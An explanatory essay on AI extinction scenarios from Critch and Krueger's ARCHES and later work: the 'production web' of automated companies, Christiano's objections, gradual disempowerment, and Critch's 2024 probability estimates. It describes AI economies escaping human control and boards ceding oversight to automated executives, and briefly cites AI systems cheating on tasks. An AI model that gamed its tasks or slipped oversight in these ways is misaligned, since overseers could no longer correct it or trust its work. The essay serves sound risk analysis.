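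In one variation of the story, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules then attract more of the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. These variations explain the idea well but are weak evidence for it, because Critch wrote them all to end the same way. A version in which the largest economies jointly license the companies would be a harder test of the idea.

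Critch applied the same idea to war. Two countries use AI to detect attacks, and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, and everyone dies. Whether machines retaliate automatically or humans retaliate after reading the report makes no difference, because the underlying process, using major threats to deter major threats, is the same.

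### When the economy becomes prepotent

At first, people could still end the process if every owner, manager and government agreed to stop using the software, so the production web is not yet prepotent. It becomes prepotent once the companies no longer need human workers, suppliers or customers and their facilities are too widespread and well defended for people to destroy. If only one of these changes happened, people might still be able to stop the companies, through a strike or by force. Critch also mentioned that the facilities are intertwined with people's basic needs. This is a weaker reason, because the definition concerns what people can do, not what they would be willing to do. People who depend on the companies for food might still be able to shut them down, though the consequences would be terrible.

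In the version with automated banks, governments find no way to close the web without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Resistance from those people would not make the web prepotent, because the definition assumes that everyone agrees to stop it. Only the companies' own power to resist would count, so the web might still be stoppable when the governments give up. If it remained stoppable until the end, people could have prevented the extinction at any point through political agreement. ARCHES set aside extinction of this kind. To prevent extinction by a prepotent economy, people would have to reach agreement before the economy became prepotent.

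### Christiano's objection and Critch's answer

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, argued in the comments that the story depends on ordinary misalignment. Competition explains why companies produce and invest as much as possible, but not what happens to the proceeds. A company whose AI systems were aligned with its shareholders could automate fully, compete just as hard, and still use its wealth for the shareholders' benefit. If food and oxygen were running short, its systems would work as hard to secure them as they did to build factories. An aligned automated chief executive would also discuss the danger with the board. Christiano thought that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, so competition would not force companies to give them up.

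Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board increasingly tells it to act without meeting first. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch pointed to antitrust law when discussing this failure, five years before the subscribers' lawsuit.

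Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, since a number very close to 1 can behave very differently from 1:

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−44

As a model of a company, this assumes that small errors accumulate over a million decisions and that nobody corrects them. Meetings with the board would correct some of them, so the board's decision to give up the meetings matters a great deal to Critch's answer.

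Christiano replied that a system that keeps people happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. Critch would have said "imperfectly aligned", but was willing to call the companies in the story misaligned. The dispute is therefore partly about the word "misaligned" and partly about whether better alignment between each system and its user would prevent the disaster. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, thought it mostly would, because honest AI advisers would warn the governments of the major powers, which are few enough to reach an agreement and strong enough to enforce it.

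Critch described a case in which such an agreement comes too late. Two competing cultures both want to preserve human values, but a subculture in one of them comes to favor efficiency over those values. The shift is too subtle to prompt leaders on either side to negotiate. The subculture's automated companies make its side more productive, and by the time this threatens the other side, the leaders can no longer suppress the subculture. The other side then lets a similar subculture develop. The technology is aligned with the people in these subcultures, but those people don't put human survival first.

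This case is a better answer to Christiano than the production web because it doesn't require an AI system to betray its owner. But it does require some powerful people to care too little about survival, and the leaders' AI advisers to miss or play down a trend that will eventually remove those leaders from power. In April 2021 Christiano published a similar story as an example of alignment failure. Critch agreed with a commenter that the story would not seem very plausible if either the alignment failure or the coordination failure were much less severe. So even in Critch's view, better alignment could prevent some disasters of this kind.

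### Gradual disempowerment

Krueger returned to the subject in January 2025 as a co-author, with Jan Kulveit and others, of *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that incremental AI development could erode human influence over society to the point of existential catastrophe, even without any single transformative advance. Earlier work had mostly examined AI's effects on one social system at a time, but *Gradual Disempowerment* considered the economy, culture and the state together. These systems serve people partly because they depend on them, for instance as workers, audiences and taxpayers. If AI fills those roles, that dependence weakens in all three systems, and people who lose influence in one find it harder to resist losing it in another. For example, companies that no longer employ many people could still use their wealth to shape the laws that might restrain them.

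This is a partial reply to Shulman, who relied on governments to step in. A state that gets its revenue and security from machines has less reason to listen to its citizens. The catastrophe is also broader than in ARCHES, because it includes outcomes where humanity survives but permanently loses its influence.

The main criticism is that the scenario's mechanism assumes technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in both this scenario and another gradual one. The assumption needs a defense, because people who are losing their jobs and political influence might interrupt the progress, for example by voting for restrictions while their votes still count. They could also ask AI systems how to keep their influence, much as Christiano expected an aligned chief executive to warn its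 board. But good advice might involve radically reforming the government, and AI systems that companies and governments have designed to support existing institutions might refuse to help with that.

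## Which route is most likely, and how likely

A story such as the production web can show that a route to extinction is coherent, but not how likely it is. Critch and Krueger gave no probability for extinction caused by AI in ARCHES. The only extinction risk they estimated themselves was from natural causes, which they put at no more than about 1% per century. In the interview, Critch ranked the ways AI might cause extinction, and in October 2024 published percentages for two of them.

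Critch and Krueger quoted a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability that such machines would be "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run (for example, by causing extinction) was 5%. The median for "extremely good" was 20%. The 5% could include disasters other than extinction, and it applies only if somebody builds the machines.

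In the interview, Critch ranked the side effects of many interacting systems as a more likely cause of extinction than the misalignment of a single system. This ranking doesn't determine the total probability of extinction, since it would hold if the two probabilities were 2% and 1%, or 50% and 35%.

### Why companies might solve alignment first

The argument about externalities explains how aligned AI systems could cause extinction. Critch had a separate argument for expecting companies to align their systems in the first place:

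1. A company can't sell a powerful AI system that won't do what its customers want.
2. Companies therefore have strong financial reasons to solve single/single alignment, including the problem of keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions.
3. Once they solve it, the technology leaves the laboratory and spreads through the economy.
4. No company earns much by preventing harm that arises from the interaction of many companies' systems, so multi/multi problems remain neglected.

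*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* reproduces Critch's explanation of the timing. Alignment researchers had long warned that AI would become powerful before anyone knew how to align it. Critch felt "deja vu" because the same researchers were now putting off the multi-stakeholder problems until they had solved alignment. As soon as they succeed, companies can start selling the technology, which leaves no time to prepare for those problems.

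Progress on alignment could therefore bring the danger closer. But Critch and Krueger considered alignment a prerequisite for everything more complicated, so this is a reason to work on both problems at once rather than to leave systems unaligned.

The weakest step is the inference that because customers want alignment, companies will provide as much of it as humanity needs. ARCHES quotes Jason Matheny, who wrote in 2007 that extinction risks are market failures because an individual gets no perceptible benefit from paying to reduce them. Critch used similar reasoning about multi/multi problems, but it also applies to a single misaligned system. If such a system killed everyone, its maker would bear only a tiny part of the loss. The maker therefore has a reason to fund as much alignment work as customers will pay for, but little reason to fund more.

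According to Shah's summary of the interview, Critch would recommend delegation involving many stakeholders to a researcher with no strong preference, with transparency second and robustness third. The ranking reflects where an extra researcher would add most, rather than which problem is most important. Robustness came last because companies already had commercial reasons to work on it. Transparency was not yet profitable in 2020, but Critch expected that it soon would be. Critch thought following this ranking mattered far less than choosing a field one finds intellectually enriching and relevant to existential safety.

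### Whether alignment good enough to sell is good enough

Krueger did not share Critch's confidence in the market, and wrote in an online discussion of Shah's summary that economic incentives would not solve single/single alignment well enough or soon enough. Shah agreed with Krueger and suggested that this difference with Critch might largely explain why Shah focused on aligning individual systems while Critch preferred multi/multi problems.

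A product can sell well and still be unsafe. Customers may accept a system that sometimes disobeys them if it is useful or cheap enough, and they can't object to faults they don't notice.

The low cheating rates fit Critch's expectation that companies can make systems much more obedient when they try. But the high rates count against the claim that a company can't sell a misaligned product. Customers evidently accept a system that often cheats if it is useful or cheap enough, and they can't object to cheating they don't notice. Even at the best rate, 0.8%, the chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%.

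### Shah's estimate and trust in institutions

In 2020 Shah estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from a failure of intent alignment, assuming that longtermists (people who give priority to the long-term future) did nothing to prevent it. Most such estimates are for the actual world, where longtermists do work on the problem. Shah had heard estimates ranging from below 1% to 80% from people who had thought about the subject a great deal.

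Shah was inclined to give a similar probability to catastrophe from structural risks, which arise from the way many AI systems change society and include the multi/multi dangers in ARCHES. Critch thought those dangers were far more likely than misalignment to cause extinction. Shah found this less persuasive because governments, regulators and national security agencies already try to prevent such harms, especially any that could plausibly kill everyone. This is a direct reply to Critch's point that diffuse harms are nobody's job, since dealing with them is a large part of a government's job.

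Krueger answered that these institutions were failing on climate change. Shah accepted this as a point against this view, though perhaps a weaker one than Krueger thought, and pointed out that American institutions supply water and electricity, teach children to read and have so far avoided nuclear war.

They also disagreed about speed. Krueger offered a more extreme version of the thought experiment about faster thinking, in which everyone wakes up tomorrow a million times smarter. Shah roughly agreed with Krueger's prediction for that case but did not find it persuasive, because Shah's optimism assumed there would be no such sudden jump, though it did not require technology to keep advancing at its 2020 pace.

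The historical precedents in ARCHES also differ in speed, since the ozone problem developed slowly and the flash crash was sudden. A gradual takeover of the economy by machines would probably take years, like the ozone problem, which gives some support to Shah. However, CFCs were one family of chemicals, and countries could ban them without giving up much of their economic growth. Climate change is a closer comparison in that respect. In a sudden crisis, only rules and technical safeguards already in place would help.

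Shah's view of the probabilities didn't settle which problem a computer scientist should work on, and Shah ended up quite uncertain which to recommend. Within effective altruism, the movement that funded much of this research, Shah thought perhaps 10 to 100 times as much effort was going into intent alignment as into governance and multi/multi problems. This imbalance favored Critch's advice. But Shah expected each unit of work to achieve more on intent alignment, because it was a single technical problem with less uncertainty about what to do. Shah also noted that humanity had dealt with past collective dangers mainly through regulation, without much help from technical research.

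### Industrial dehumanization

Critch put numbers on both routes in October 2024, in a post called *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024). They depend on when developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Critch gave a 20% chance that this would happen in 2025 and an 80% chance that it would happen before the end of 2029. Critch thought humanity had only about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI, and divided the other 85% between two routes:

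| | Loss of control of an early AGI system | Industrial dehumanization |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction by this route | 35% | 50% |
| Main period of danger | Before 2030 (28%) | 2030 to 2040 (40%) |
| Last human deaths, if it happens in that period | Before 2040 | 2040 to 2050 |

The 28% and 40% are each four-fifths of the figure above them. For loss of control, the main period is when extinction becomes inevitable, and the deaths follow. In a comment on the post, Critch quoted the passage on industrial dehumanization with 44% instead of 40%. 44% is four-fifths of 55%, but Critch used 50% and a total of 85% in the same comment, so the 44% was probably an arithmetic error.

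Critch uses "industrial dehumanization" to mean a process, much like the production web, in which industries automate until together they can sustain an economy without humans. He divided industries into a "machine economy", which makes and maintains machines, and a "human economy", which serves people. The machine economy includes mining, construction, manufacturing and freight. The human economy includes health care, agriculture, education and entertainment. As the machine economy grows and the human economy shrinks, people die from pollution, lack of resources, war or a combination.

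The 50% is the probability, as seen from 2024, that industrial dehumanization causes human extinction. On Critch's figures, people have a 65% chance of getting through the first danger. If they do, the chance that industrial dehumanization then kills them is 50/65, or about 77%. So Critch expected extinction to be more likely than not even if developers kept control of the first AGI systems.

The figures match the ranking in the interview, since the gradual route accounts for 59% of the total risk. In 2020 Critch emphasized side effects that nobody wants, but in 2024 Critch expected the process to continue mainly because some people would accept the result, an attitude Critch called "successionism". Some successionists hate humanity, some regard AI systems as its children, and others care more about their own goals or don't look far enough ahead. Critch expected 1–10% of humans to tolerate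 the dehumanization of the economy and gain power through it, until machines replaced them too. This could happen even if their AI systems were perfectly obedient.

Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch thought that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, were comfortable with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. These colleagues were not a random sample, and what people say about the distant future is a poor guide to what they would do as the danger approached. Even if the percentages are right, they do not show how a small minority would overcome everyone else.

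The process ends in extinction only if the machine economy becomes self-sufficient, the rest of humanity fails to stop it, and humans can't survive in the resulting world. If these three steps are equally likely, each given the ones before it, each needs a probability of about 92% to produce the 77% figure. At 70% each, the result would be about 34%. Critch's estimate requires high confidence in every step, and he defends some steps in the post much more fully than others.

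### Objections to the forecast

One reader of the post doubted that industrial dehumanization would progress far enough to kill anyone, because technology advanced enough for machines to run the whole economy would probably also allow a much faster catastrophe. Even if people kept control of their AI systems, the reader argued, somebody might use them, deliberately or by accident, to kill everyone quickly.

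Critch agreed that if all humans were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the most likely cause. Industrial dehumanization, the more gradual route, matters in the estimate because the estimate runs to 2050. Critch also explained that the 35% and the 50% do not overlap. If an AI system escapes control and then builds an economy that kills people, the deaths count only toward the 35%. These points answer the objection about timing, but they do not address a rapid catastrophe caused by people who control their AI systems. Critch included armed conflict among the ways industrial dehumanization could kill, so some wars might fall under the 50%. A single attack with an engineered disease, before the economy had changed much, would not count as industrial dehumanization.

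Another reader argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. On this view, the difficulty is getting them to agree that extinction is coming and how to prevent it, and AI tools for research and debate could help with both. A slow process would leave years to use those tools. This is a good objection to the importance Critch gave to successionists, but people would have to reach agreement while they still had enough power to act on it.

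Critch's remedy was to keep the human economy strong. Industries that serve people have a commercial interest in keeping them alive, and could lobby for laws that protect them. Critch described the aim as "regulatory capture" by humanity, with humans acting as a special interest group against machines, and co-founded a health care company partly for this reason. When a reader asked how humans could maintain such influence without economic, political or military power, Critch replied that they couldn't, and that humans must keep some power to avoid extinction, almost by definition. So the remedy works only if people start early. It also needs worldwide coordination, because a country that protected its human economy might fall behind one that didn't.

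In another online discussion, Critch again put the chance of extinction from interactions among individually "safe" AGI systems at about 50%. A reader suggested asking those systems to solve the cooperation problem, but added that this would fail if they were bad at the philosophical questions involved. Critch had no account of how humanity would succeed. Critch's best guess was a global system of rules or norms covering all use of computing power, but Critch was not optimistic about it.

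### Estimates in 2026

Critch's 85% was well above most estimates that people in the field made public in 2026. In February, 59 leaders and researchers at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Those figures include disempowerment without extinction, so the gap between their views and Critch's is larger than the numbers suggest. People who attend such a meeting are also likely to be more worried than other experts. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author was closer to Critch, writing in an essay for Imagining the Digital Future (2026) that complete disempowerment and extinction, whether sudden or gradual, "could be more likely than not".

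David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British research program on safeguarding AI, put the probability of doom at under 5% in the podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2026), down from more than 70% in 2022. The estimate fell because Dalrymple came to believe that many AI systems will be good and will form a coalition against dangerous ones. Much of the evidence for this belief came from questioning successive models, an experience Dalrymple admitted could not be passed on to others. Dalrymple did not expect governments to agree to slow down, because China is trying to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment.

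Yet Dalrymple also considered it "100% inevitable" that biological humans will gradually lose power to AI, and did not think this was necessarily bad. So the difference between 5% and 85% is mainly about what happens to people after they lose power. Critch expected that they would eventually die, while Dalrymple thought good AI systems might look after them.

Critch has also written about the values that AI systems might share with people, in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, published in February 2026 according to Critch's list of posts. In the Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch on How AI Learns from Culture (and Why It Matters)*, Critch calls the search for the "best" values a philosophical trap and argues that what people do with AGI matters more than when it arrives. Critch gave the 85% estimate in October 2024, before this work, and even then presented it as a forecast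 that people could change.
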